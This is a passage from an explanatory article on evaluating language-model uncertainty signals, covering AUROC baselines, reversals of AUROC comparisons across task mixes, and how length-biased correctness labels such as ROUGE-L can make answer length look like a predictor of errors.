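Identifying hard tasks can be useful, because a reviewer with one answer to each question may not care whether an answer is risky because the question is hard or because the model made a slip. But a signal used this way should have to beat a simple list of task types, which can be a strong baseline. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) studied predictions of which agents succeed on which tasks. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806, even though this can't distinguish tasks within a benchmark. Even giving all tasks the same difficulty produced 0.715, because the agents' abilities also affect the score.

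Deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires a signal that works within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Under the same budgets, using predicted difficulty to decide which tasks should get more computation worked better than stopping runs.

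A method can have the higher AUROC within every task and still have the lower AUROC on some mixtures of those tasks, because pooling adds comparisons between tasks. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 outputs. In 238 pairs of methods, the same method had the higher AUROC overall and within each task, but in 62 of those pairs the overall result reversed under a different mix of tasks. Only 13 of the 62 reversals held on separate data under all three definitions of a correct answer, so many of the others may have been due to noise or the labels. Reporting AUROC for each task as well as for the mixture lets readers see which result applies to their own mix.

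### Correctness labels that favour a signal

Mistakes in the correctness labels can also make a signal look informative. Many evaluations mark an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. A common measure of this overlap, ROUGE-L F1, penalises extra words, so a long correct answer can score too low to count as right. Some risk signals also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers tend to look riskier.

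Suppose a model gives 50 long and 50 short answers, and 40 of each are correct. Length carries no information about errors, so ranking long answers as riskier has an AUROC of 0.5. If ten of the correct long answers are wrongly labeled as errors, there are 20 labeled errors among the long answers and 10 among the short ones, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.62. A larger test set with the same labeling bias would only make this false result more statistically significant.

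Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed why such mistakes are worse than random ones. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the signal, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

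With a = 0.95 and b = 0.80, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.725. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the signals keep their order on average. When the mistakes depend on length, signals that also depend on length gain or lose more than others, which can change the order.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four models and four sets of questions. Using answer length as the risk score was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between text embeddings, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. The team therefore recommends using such judges after checking them against human labels, but warns that using the same model for both the label and the risk signal could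 create a new shared bias. The tests covered brief answers to factual questions, which are easier to judge than long texts.

A high AUROC for answer length is a reason to inspect the labels by hand, starting with long answers marked wrong. If those labels are correct, length does predict errors, and other signals should beat that baseline. Shuffling a signal's scores among answers of similar length shows whether the signal adds information beyond length. In the example with 100 answers, every such shuffle would also score 0.62.
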